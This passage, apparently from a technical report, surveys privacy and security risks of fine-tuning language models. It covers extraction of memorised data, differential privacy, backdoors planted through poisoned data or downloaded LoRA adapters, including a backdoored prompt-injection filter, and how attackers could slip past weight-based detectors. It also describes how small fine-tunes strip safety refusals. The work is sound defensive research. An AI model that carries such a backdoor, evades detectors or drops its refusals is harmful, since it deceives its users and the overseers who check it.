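A membership test that wrongly flags few non-members can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a test detects 10% of members, the people whose records were in the training data, and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. An attacker applies it to 10,000 people, of whom 100 are members. The test flags 10 of the members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 10 of the 109 people flagged, about 9%, are members.

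If half of the 10,000 people were members, the same test would make 500 correct accusations and 50 false ones, so 91% of its accusations would be right. Researchers often evaluate tests on groups like this, which makes the tests look more reliable than they would be on the general public. An attacker checking extracted phone numbers also has better odds. If a third of the guesses are right, as they were for Llama with numbers that appeared once, most of the guesses the test flags will be right.

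Membership inference doesn't necessarily show which records an attacker could extract. Noor, Lyu and Jiang report that one test separated members from non-members with a score above 0.96 on several models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same test scored only 0.544 at predicting which members' secrets would leak, but that figure comes from different, ordinary training runs, in which the test also detected membership poorly, with scores of 0.51 to 0.74. It is safer for a company to measure extraction directly than to rely on a membership score.

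### Leaks from the original training data

Fine-tuning can also make a model reveal data from its original training, which may be about people with no connection to the law firm. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six models on names and email addresses from the Enron collection, then on unrelated Wikipedia text, which made the addresses harder to recover by asking for them. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on examples the models had generated themselves, without supplying any true addresses.

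This increased the number of addresses they could recover by 6 to 21 out of 100, depending on the model. GPT-2 Medium went from 42 to 63. With the same adapters, a version of GPT-2 Medium that had never seen the 100 addresses got 13 right, the same number as before. It probably guessed those 13, because company addresses usually follow a pattern. This control is the study's best evidence that fine-tuning recovered information from earlier training and did not just improve the guessing.

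The attack works only if the attacker knows the people's names and the format of the answer, and can fine-tune the model and see its token probabilities. It worked much less well on names paired with random values. It also recovered almost no additional records from models that had gone through machine unlearning, though after moderate unlearning, one model still output 71 of 100 addresses without any attack.

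Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, tried to recover any training text rather than a particular person's details. They fine-tuned three Llama chat models on unsuitable data, then gave the models inputs designed to confuse them. Of 500 outputs per model, between 2.8% and 6.0% contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that exactly matched text in a public training collection. Allowing up to ten wrong tokens raised the figures to between 8.6% and 18.8%. An earlier fine-tuning attack had reached at most 1.4% for exact matches.

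This attacker needs the model's weights and can't choose which text comes out. Much of the recovered text was structured material such as software metadata, so the rates do not measure how often private records would appear. The results also depended on the type of fine-tuning. On Llama 2-Chat, fine-tuning on ordinary question-and-answer data produced fewer exact matches than no fine-tuning (0.7% compared with 1.2%) but more near-matches.

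The evidence is better for commercial models, but researchers disagree about its extent. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. They report that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this headline measure is invalid because it counts any match of five or more words. Researchers usually require about 37 words, since a phrase as short as "two cups on the table" could easily match by coincidence. The summaries in the prompts might also give away some of the wording. The measure also pools matches from 100 generated passages per excerpt, which leaves a lot of room for chance.

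A breakdown by Liu and colleagues supports part of this criticism. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. But for *Coraline*, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of the book. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction and describes an earlier experiment in which fine-tuned ChatGPT produced parts of *New York Times* articles.

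In the study's two comparisons with unrelated books, chance matches were well below its results. A stricter check would be to run the same procedure on comparable text the model had never seen, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends. Fine-tuning can clearly bring out long passages of some well-known books, but the average share of a book it recovers is still uncertain.

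### Cleaning the data and testing the model

The most dependable protection is to remove secrets before training. The law firm could replace every account number with a placeholder, and the model would still learn to summarise contracts. This works only for secrets the firm can identify. A software filter may find every account number but miss a sentence describing an unannounced merger.

Removing duplicates can also substantially reduce extraction, according to evidence cited in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026). But a program that deletes identical emails won't notice one phone number in the signatures of fifty different emails, so a company also needs to count how often each sensitive value appears. Even this may not be enough, since the Enron models revealed many numbers that appeared only once. Blocking exact copies in the model's answers isn't enough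 either, because an attacker may be able to get the same information in other words.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues recommend stopping training as soon as results on held-out records stop improving, and using the lowest learning rate that still trains the model adequately. Each step reduced memorisation in their tests, but neither eliminated it. In *AI Safety*, a thesis on medical text, Savine (2024) found that memorisation also rose with the rank of the LoRA adapter, although the increase levelled off.

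*TRAP* also proposes training a model on half of the data and penalising it whenever it gives a token a much higher probability than a model trained on the other half does. In a test with 20 rare secrets, this reduced memorisation to nearly the level of an untrained model, with almost no loss in performance. However, the final model learns from only half the data, and nobody has tested the method against an attacker who adapts to it.

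A company can check its precautions by planting test strings, often called canaries. It adds invented secrets to the training data and sees how easily they come out. Savine gives the usual score, exposure, as

$$\mathrm{exposure}(r) = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \mathrm{rank}(r)$$

where $R$ is the set of all possible secrets of that type and $\mathrm{rank}(r)$ is the position of the planted secret $r$ when they are sorted by probability. For a four-digit code there are 10,000 possibilities. If the planted code comes first, its exposure is about 13.3. If it comes 5,000th, its exposure is 1, which is what one would expect from an average guess.

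Canaries are most informative if the company plants them different numbers of times in the training data and also tries to extract them. High exposure is a warning, but it only moderately predicted which secrets Noor, Lyu and Jiang could recover. Low exposure for invented phone numbers doesn't show that a real client's unusual story is safe.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training, even if nobody knows which records are sensitive. A training method $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if

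$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for every set $S$ of possible trained models. A small $\varepsilon$ means that training would produce almost the same range of models with or without the record, so an attacker can learn little about whether it was there. The constant $\delta$ allows a small exception to this limit. It should be well below one divided by the number of records.

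The standard method, DP-SGD, changes how training updates the weights. For each record $i$ in a batch of $B$ records, the program calculates a gradient $g_i$, which determines how that record alone would adjust the weights. It then computes

$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right), \qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

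The formula on the left shrinks any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$, which is called clipping, so an unusual record can't have an outsized effect. The formula on the right sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise, whose size depends on $\sigma$, to hide whatever effect each record still has. The program uses $\tilde g$ to update the weights and tracks the total privacy loss across updates.

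Clipping gradients without adding noise reduces accuracy only slightly but gives unreliable protection. When Noor, Lyu and Jiang clipped gradients, the share of secrets that Llama leaked after ten repetitions fell from 64.4% to 2.2%. After 50 repetitions, the share was 100% with or without clipping. For Gemma-3-1B, clipping increased the share at 50 repetitions from 61.7% to 83.3%.

With noise added at $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, they recovered none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts across the four models. As the table shows, accuracy was considerably lower with private training than with ordinary training. The last column is an F1 score, which combines the share of personal details the model found with the share of its answers that were right.

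| Model | Sorting news by topic | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Finding personal details in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9% → 77.8% | 78.8% → 47.4% | 98.9% → 78.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% → 83.3% | 86.5% → 73.8% | 99.3% → 82.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% → 74.7% | 74.6% → 58.0% | 96.7% → 74.5% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% → 47.8% | 54.1% → 32.4% | 96.5% → 63.4% |

After private training, VaultGemma did no better than chance on the sentence task, which has three possible answers. Part of the drop came from the training settings. Tuning the settings for each model reduced Gemma-2-2B's drop on this task from about 13 percentage points to 8, but Llama still dropped 32.

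Differential privacy protects only the data in the training run that uses it. Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, but after ordinary fine-tuning the model revealed 45.8% of the secrets that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data. Likewise, private fine-tuning would protect the firm's contracts but not the data from the base model's original training.

A large $\varepsilon$ gives a weak guarantee because the limit on an attack's success grows exponentially with $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find at most about 2.7% of members. At $\varepsilon = 5$, that limit rises to 99.3%. In the experiments, membership tests were close to chance at $\varepsilon = 3$, 5 and 8. Those results are encouraging, but they apply only to the attacks tested, whereas the mathematical limit covers every possible attack.

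The guarantee is weaker still for repeated information, because it applies to one training example and the privacy losses add up when the same secret appears in several. For a phone number in 50 examples, an $\varepsilon$ of 5 becomes 250, which is too weak to offer meaningful protection. To protect each client rather than each contract, the law firm would have to clip the combined effect of all the records about that client, which usually lowers accuracy even further.

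## Hidden backdoors from poisoned data and third-party adapters

A model that can memorise an account number from a single contract can also learn a harmful response from a few planted examples. If the response appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, the model has a backdoor. An attacker can plant one without reading any of the law firm's data. The attacker wants to control what the assistant does on chosen occasions and leave it working normally the rest of the time.

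### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

Suppose someone slips 50 false pairs into the firm's 3,000 contracts and summaries. Each false contract contains the same unusual phrase, and its summary leaves out the clause that limits the supplier's liability. Training then has two sums to raise at once:

$$\max_{\Phi} \; \sum_{(x,y)\in C} \log P_{\Phi}(y \mid x) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y^*)\in Q} \log P_{\Phi}(y^* \mid x \oplus t)$$

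Here $C$ is the set of honest pairs and $Q$ is the set of poisoned ones. The phrase $t$ is the trigger, $x \oplus t$ is a contract containing the trigger, and $y^*$ is the summary the attacker wants. The two sums barely conflict, because no honest contract contains $t$. The model can do well on both by writing full summaries when the phrase is absent and leaving out the clause when it is present.

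The firm would probably test the result on contracts it had held back from training. None of them contains the phrase, so the backdoor stays inactive and the scores look fine. Guessing the trigger is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. Li and colleagues also describe attacks triggered by long text templates, topics or a change of language.

A poisoned model can even score higher than a clean one on ordinary tests. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of which taught it to answer harmful requests that ended with a three-word trigger. The model then answered 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all harmful requests without it. On 100 easy science questions it scored 75%, while a model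 fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples scored 50%. The original model had scored 95%, and both fine-tuned versions lost points partly because they had stopped answering in the multiple-choice format.

### Who can supply the examples

Poisoning scraped web text requires the least access, because an attacker only has to publish or edit pages that a developer later collects. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of training text.

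Contractors who write or label training examples have more direct access to the data. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of web poisoning. If a developer trains on user ratings, an attacker can also send prompts that contain the trigger and rate the worst answers highly. In earlier experiments, researchers planted backdoors through poisoned preference data of this kind.

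A company may also fine-tune its assistant on logs of past conversations. To plant a backdoor through those logs, a malicious customer has to write a prompt containing the trigger and get the assistant to give the desired answer, and the company has to keep that exchange when it selects training data. Stored memories could make this easier, because one false entry might distort the assistant's answers in many later sessions, and each of those answers could become a training example.

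### Poisoning the original training

How easily an attacker can plant a backdoor depends on whether the backdoor requires a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the dataset. If it required 0.1% of the data, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens of malicious text, and models trained on larger datasets would be harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights, and larger models trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

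The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged output. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. For models trained on the standard amount of text, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack therefore needed roughly the same number of documents at every size, even though their share of the training data fell more than twentyfold.

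Gibberish is one of the less worrying outputs a backdoor could produce, but the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. In a second experiment, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Although the share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, runs trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates.

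Such a backdoor is much less certain to reach a finished product. Further training on clean text, for at least 1,700 steps, slowly weakened the German backdoor. It almost disappeared when the researchers then imitated safety training with German questions and English answers. However, this trained directly against the hidden behaviour, which a real developer wouldn't know to target. Souly and colleagues did not test their backdoors against realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by Anthropic, backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after the original training.

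### Poisoning fine-tuning data

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the law firm's situation. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success rate again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. They fitted the results with the formula

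$$\mathrm{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}$ is the attack success rate, $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the dataset. According to this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The share drops from 3% to 0.034%. The exact figures deserve little trust, because other formulas could fit the same data, but they show how weakly the dataset's size matters.

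A likely reason is that clean examples without the trigger give the model almost no information about what to do when the trigger appears. More clean examples add terms to the first sum in the training objective but don't change the second.

The researchers repeated the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which required only the ability to upload data. For the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The learning rate made a larger difference. In datasets of 1,000, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 at the highest setting to 90 at the lowest. GPT-3.5 Turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it would answer harmful requests. The researchers couldn't determine why, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains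 the model.

The order of the examples matters too. Poisoned examples worked best when they were spread throughout the Llama dataset. If they all came first, the long run of clean examples that followed reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. If they all came last, 20 were too few for the attack to work, but 100 were enough. An attacker who supplies data to a company usually can't choose the order, but most training programs shuffle the examples, which helps the attacker.

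Given these results, a company should judge a data filter by how many poisoned examples get through, rather than by the percentage it removes. A filter that removes 99% of 5,000 poisoned examples still leaves 50, which may be enough for a backdoor.

### Backdoors in downloaded adapters

Someone who publishes an adapter can plant a backdoor without getting poisoned data past anyone else's filter, because they choose the data, run the training and can test the result before release. The person who downloads the adapter sees a file of weights and a description. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters.

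Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied an adapter that a developer might download to label incoming prompts as benign or as prompt injections. Lelle trained versions on 546 clean examples plus a varying number of poisoned ones. Each poisoned example contained a citation of an internet standard (the trigger) followed by an injection, and was labeled "benign". An attacker who knew the trigger could then get any injection past the filter. The table shows how often the trigger worked on two sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model.

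| Poisoned examples | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 25.6% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 85.0% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

Some of these figures are averages of three or four training runs, and others come from a single run. Between the extremes, results varied a lot with the random choice of examples. With five poisoned examples, the three runs on the larger model ranged from 3% to 58%.

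Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between about 94% and 98% throughout, so a standard test would not have revealed the backdoor. The larger model was easier to poison. With 25 poisoned examples on the smaller model, the trigger worked 52.8% of the time with a rank-8 adapter and every time with adapters of rank 16 and 32.

Lelle kept the clean dataset the same size, so the study can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. Its counts are also not directly comparable with those of Souly and colleagues, who used each fine-tuning example once. Lelle trained for 200 steps of 16 examples each, which repeated each poisoned example five or six times.

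### What the model learns as the trigger

The backdoor often responded to more than the exact phrase in the training data. After 50 poisoned examples, the smaller Qwen model let injections through 96% of the time when they followed a citation of a different internet standard from the same series (RFC). Citations of other bodies' standards in the same format worked only 17% of the time. The model had apparently learned to react to the abbreviation "RFC" rather than to the general form of a technical citation.

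A Llama model with 1 billion weights, trained on the same data, instead learned to react to the first word of the trigger, "per". In the two runs where the model learned the backdoor, prefixes that began with a lowercase "per" activated it about 90% of the time or more, while other prefixes did so 10% of the time or less. Even "perfunctory" activated it. Someone might discover a backdoor like this by accident, since a user could easily type the trigger.

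Lelle also tried a longer trigger made of common words, which claimed an administrator's authorisation. It was less reliable, working 79% of the time on average, but only the trigger and close variants of it activated the backdoor. An attacker who accepts some failures can therefore get a backdoor that is harder to find.

### Merging adapters

Users often combine adapters, for example one that improves legal reasoning with one that makes the model write in French. In the simplest kind of merge, a program adds both changes to each base matrix:

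$$W' = W + s_1 B_1 A_1 + s_2 B_2 A_2$$

The constants $s_1$ and $s_2$ set the strength of each adapter. If the second adapter contains a backdoor, adding the first removes it only if the first happens to cancel the changes that create the backdoor. There is no particular reason to expect this, since two rank-16 adapters can change a matrix of width 4,096 with little overlap. Reducing $s_2$ would weaken the backdoor, but also the second adapter's useful effects.

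According to *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026), *LoRATK* (2025) showed that backdoors can spread through reused adapters. An attacker could therefore train one harmful adapter and combine it with many popular ones without access to their training data. Subtracting a trusted copy of the base model from the merged model gives only the sum of the two adapters' changes, not each adapter's contribution, so it is better to inspect each adapter before merging it.

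### Looking for backdoors in a model's behaviour

One way to inspect an adapter is to try many possible triggers and look for an unusual reaction. Lelle put 21 different prefixes in front of known injections and recorded how often each prefix $p$ made the filter label them benign. If $r_p$ is that rate and $m$ is the number of prefixes, the main warning sign is

$$\mathrm{gap} = \max_p r_p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p$$

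A clean adapter had a gap of about 0.02 because no prefix had much effect, while one trained with 25 poisoned examples had a gap of 0.70. Lelle used the average rate as a second sign of a backdoor, because one that responds to many prefixes raises the average.

With Qwen's smaller model, each measure separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the 4 clean ones, even when the list lacked the exact trigger, as long as it contained similar citations. Without similar citations, the two measures caught 83% and 87% of the poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones. For the administrator trigger, a list with nothing similar was nearly useless. The clean adapter had a gap of 0.029, while the three poisoned ones had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031.

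The thresholds correctly classified the tested Qwen 7B and Llama adapters, and Lelle concludes that they carry over to other models without adjustment. But in the test with the administrator trigger, a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031 on the longer list of prefixes, which is above the 0.025 threshold and would have caused a false alarm. Four clean adapters were too few to set a dependable threshold.

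The method would also be harder to apply to the law firm's assistant. Testers know what a successful attack on a filter looks like because a filter has only two possible labels, but a summary can go wrong in many ways, and a tester who happened to type the right trigger might still not notice one missing clause.

### Looking for backdoors in the weights

A program can also examine the adapter file without running the model, which avoids having to guess the trigger. For each adapted matrix, Lelle calculated

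$$s = \frac{\lVert BA \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{in}}\, d_{\mathrm{out}}}}$$

The numerator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $BA$, and the denominator adjusts for the size of the matrix, so $s$ is the typical size of the change the adapter makes to one weight. Lelle then measured how much $s$ varied across each adapter's 196 matrices. On the smaller Qwen model, it varied more in every poisoned adapter than in any clean one.

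On the 7-billion-weight (7B) model, this measure almost stopped working. The probability that a random poisoned adapter scored higher than a random clean one fell from 1 to about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The best of 19 such measures caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. The matrices' random starting values affected the score more than the poisoning did. An attacker could exploit this by training the same backdoor from several random starting points and publishing the version that looks most normal. In Lelle's data, every poisoned 7B adapter from one of the three starting points scored below the highest-scoring clean adapter.

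Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report much better results with a different method. They break each change $BA$ into separate directions, whose strengths are the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$. Two of their measures are

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j, \qquad \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k}$$

If one direction accounts for nearly all the change, $E$ is close to 1 and $H$ is close to 0. If all 16 directions of a rank-16 adapter are equally strong, $E$ is about 0.06 and $H$ is about 2.8. The researchers expected backdoors to concentrate the change in a few directions, because linking a trigger to a fixed response is a simple task. They computed five measures for each of four attention matrices (which let a model combine information from different tokens) and trained a simple classifier on the resulting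 20 numbers.

For each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the experiment used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to calibrate the classifier, and 50 of each to test it. The classifier made no mistakes, but the poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the calibration set, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The experiment therefore shows that the method recognises new copies of familiar attacks, but not how well it would recognise unfamiliar ones. With only 50 clean test adapters per family, even a detector that wrongly flags 5.8% of clean adapters would have a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms. On a site with 100,000 clean adapters, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false alarms.

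The two studies also differ on what a backdoor looks like. Lelle found that measures of concentration performed close to chance, although a version of $H$ for the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately, did well on the smaller model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the most informative measure varied by model family. Their adapters changed only the attention matrices of a single layer, while Lelle's changed both kinds of matrix in every layer. Backdoors may have no general signature, only patterns specific to a model and training set-up.

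Lelle's experiments suggest a possible blind spot in the second detector. In a poisoned model, he replaced the outputs of one type of feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers with those from a clean adapter, which cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to as little as 3%. Doing the same with one type of attention matrix never brought it below 47%. If an attacker adapted only the feed-forward matrices, a detector that examines attention matrices would have nothing to measure.

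Neither study tested its detector against an attacker who knew about it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker might spread the harmful change over more directions, which might make the backdoor less reliable. A publisher can also run a public detector privately and keep retraining an adapter until it passes. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that an unknown publisher's adapter is safe, though a warning is a good reason to reject it.

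### Attacks that fail on other models

Like detectors, attacks that work on one model don't always work on another. Li and colleagues tested several published attacks under the same conditions. Those that edit a model's weights directly, instead of poisoning its training data, had succeeded on earlier models but were much less effective on modern open ones. Another attack poisons examples in one language so that the backdoor also works in others. Earlier research had reported almost perfect results on larger models, but the attack failed completely in these tests, on models with 1 to 4 billion weights.

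The first result is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses a recent open model. The second is weak evidence about large commercial models, because the attack originally succeeded on larger models than the ones where it failed. Lelle's backdoor was also easier to implant in the larger Qwen model. Testing an attack on a small model to save money could therefore understate its danger.

Li and colleagues also found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another. For example, the law firm could check every contract in its training data and still get a backdoor from an adapter it downloaded later.

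### Model files that run code

A backdoor in a model's weights changes the model's answers, but a malicious model file can also attack the computer that loads it. Python programs have often saved models in the pickle format, which stores the numbers that make up the weights along with instructions for rebuilding the model. An attacker can add other instructions, for example to copy passwords or take control of the machine. These instructions run when a program loads the file, before anyone has typed a prompt.

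The security company JFrog reported malicious files of this type on Hugging Face in 2024. Hadad's malicious upload to Vertex AI showed in 2026 that the problem persists.

Malicious code in a model file and backdoors in a model's weights need different checks. A malware scanner may find suspicious instructions in a pickle file, but it isn't designed to detect a backdoor in an adapter's weights. Testing a model's answers requires loading the model first, which can run any malicious code in the file. An organisation that has to open an untrusted file can do so on an isolated machine with no passwords or client data.

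### File formats, signatures and provenance

Safer file formats contain no executable instructions. The most common one, safetensors, stores only the weights and a description of how they are arranged, so a program can load them without running anything from the file. This prevents the pickle attack but not backdoors, since a safetensors file can still hold the weights of a poisoned adapter. Some models also come with their own Python code, which may be unsafe and which the loading software runs if the user allows it.

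A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since someone signed it with a particular secret key. Checking the signature on the copy the platform loaded would have exposed the replacement file in Hadad's attack. However, a signature does not show that the signer is honest or competent. Someone who trains a backdoored adapter can give it a valid signature. So can an attacker who steals a trusted publisher's key, so the publisher needs a way to withdraw a key and warn users.

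Provenance records are most useful after a dataset is found to contain poisoned examples, because a company with good records can find and retrain every adapter that used it. However, a malicious publisher can leave the poisoned examples out of the record. A record that the training service generates and signs itself is harder to falsify. It can include a fingerprint of each input file, which proves that the service used exactly that file. The fingerprint cannot show whether any examples in the file are malicious, so someone still has to examine the data.

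## How fine-tuning weakens safety training

An organisation can check every file it trains on and still end up with a less safe model. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. Later fine-tuning changes the same weights and can make the model refuse harmful requests less often, even when no trigger is present. The law firm's tests on held-back contracts would miss this too, because they contain no harmful requests.

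### The first demonstrations

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers. This cost less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds not covered by the ten examples. Fine-tuning on 10 to 100 such examples also undid most of the safety training in Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta. Its developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for that training.

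To measure the damage, the researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 then graded each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary public datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with helpful answers. This weakened safety too, though less than the harmful examples did. They give the example of a company that builds a chatbot for high-school students. The company has no reason to suspect its training data, so it may trust the original safety training and skip the tests that would reveal the problem.

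### Results on newer models

Fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that had refused almost all harmful requests answered up to 85.7% of them after training on 100 harmless examples. General ability suffered much less, with accuracy on science questions falling by about 10%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although harmful training data did more damage.

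But harmless fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Li and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 5,000 Alpaca examples and then made 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 82% to 95% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and barely changed on Qwen3-4B-Instruct (100% to 99%). When they mixed 250 harmful examples into the training data, refusals dropped to 4% and 6%, respectively.

It is hard to say why 5,000 harmless examples did no damage in one study when 100 did so much in another. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduces the early loss of refusals, but that this protection weakens as the training set grows, so LoRA probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The models also started with different safety training, and the studies measured safety differently. Li and colleagues counted phrases such as "I cannot", while Guo and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer was unsafe.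 The 85.7% figure was also the worst result, not a typical one. A company can't tell from the dataset alone how fine-tuning will affect its model's safety, so it has to test the fine-tuned model.

The outcome also depends on how the training is done. Li and colleagues deliberately attacked the same Llama model and the Qwen model with training data that contained nothing harmful. In a test with 50 requests, refusals fell from 74% to 6% on the Llama model and from 100% to 22% on the Qwen model.

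### Why refusals are so fragile

One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first words of an answer. A language model continues the text already there, so an answer that begins "I can't help with that" will probably go on as a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2025) found that even models without safety training gave far fewer harmful answers when the answer began with a refusal. It also found that harmful fine-tuning changed the probabilities of the first few tokens the most. Harmless training data could have a similar effect, since nearly every answer in it begins with help instead of a refusal.

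Guo and colleagues provide some support for this. They started a fine-tuned model's answers with a fixed refusal phrase, without changing any weights, which halved the harmful answers but did not eliminate them. The opening mattered less in a model that hadn't lost its refusals. Kuo, Smith and Yadav's *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that changing the opening words of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to favour compliance raised harmful answers only from 13% to 20%.

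Other explanations concern the weights. Let $L_{\text{safe}}$ measure how unlikely the model finds the refusals it ought to give. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, then

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx g_{\text{safe}}^{\top}\,\Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta$$

where $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the gradient of $L_{\text{safe}}$ and $H$ describes its curvature, meaning how quickly that gradient changes as the weights move. The first term is positive when the new task pushes the weights in a direction that makes refusals less likely. Several research groups have blamed this overlap, known as gradient conflict, and in particular a few unusual training examples that cause most of it.

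Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on high-conflict, low-conflict and randomly chosen examples. All three sets damaged safety to a similar degree. Conflict may be enough to remove refusals, but it isn't necessary, so a company can't protect its model just by deleting the conflicting examples.

Their own explanation is closer to the second term. They estimated how sensitive the model's refusals are to changes in different directions, using the matrix

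$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for the $i$-th of $N$ refusals. Its largest eigenvalue gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. On the model before safety training, this one direction accounted for 49.1% of the sensitivity across the top 64 directions, compared with 27.1% for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, but only 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on a narrow path near the model's output, which small updates can easily disturb.

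These measurements could have other explanations. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so their gradients would point in similar directions even if safety were spread widely through the model. The aligned model was also fairly insensitive before fine-tuning, and the last layer became sensitive afterwards, so that sensitivity could be a by-product of the damage.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence for the last layers' role. Guo and colleagues copied the internal values from one version of the model into the other, one layer at a time, and found that the final layer most influenced whether the model refused. In the fine-tuned version, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up higher. The model could apparently still recognise a harmful request but no longer acted on that recognition. This would explain why a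 few safety examples were enough to restore the refusals.

### Emergent misalignment

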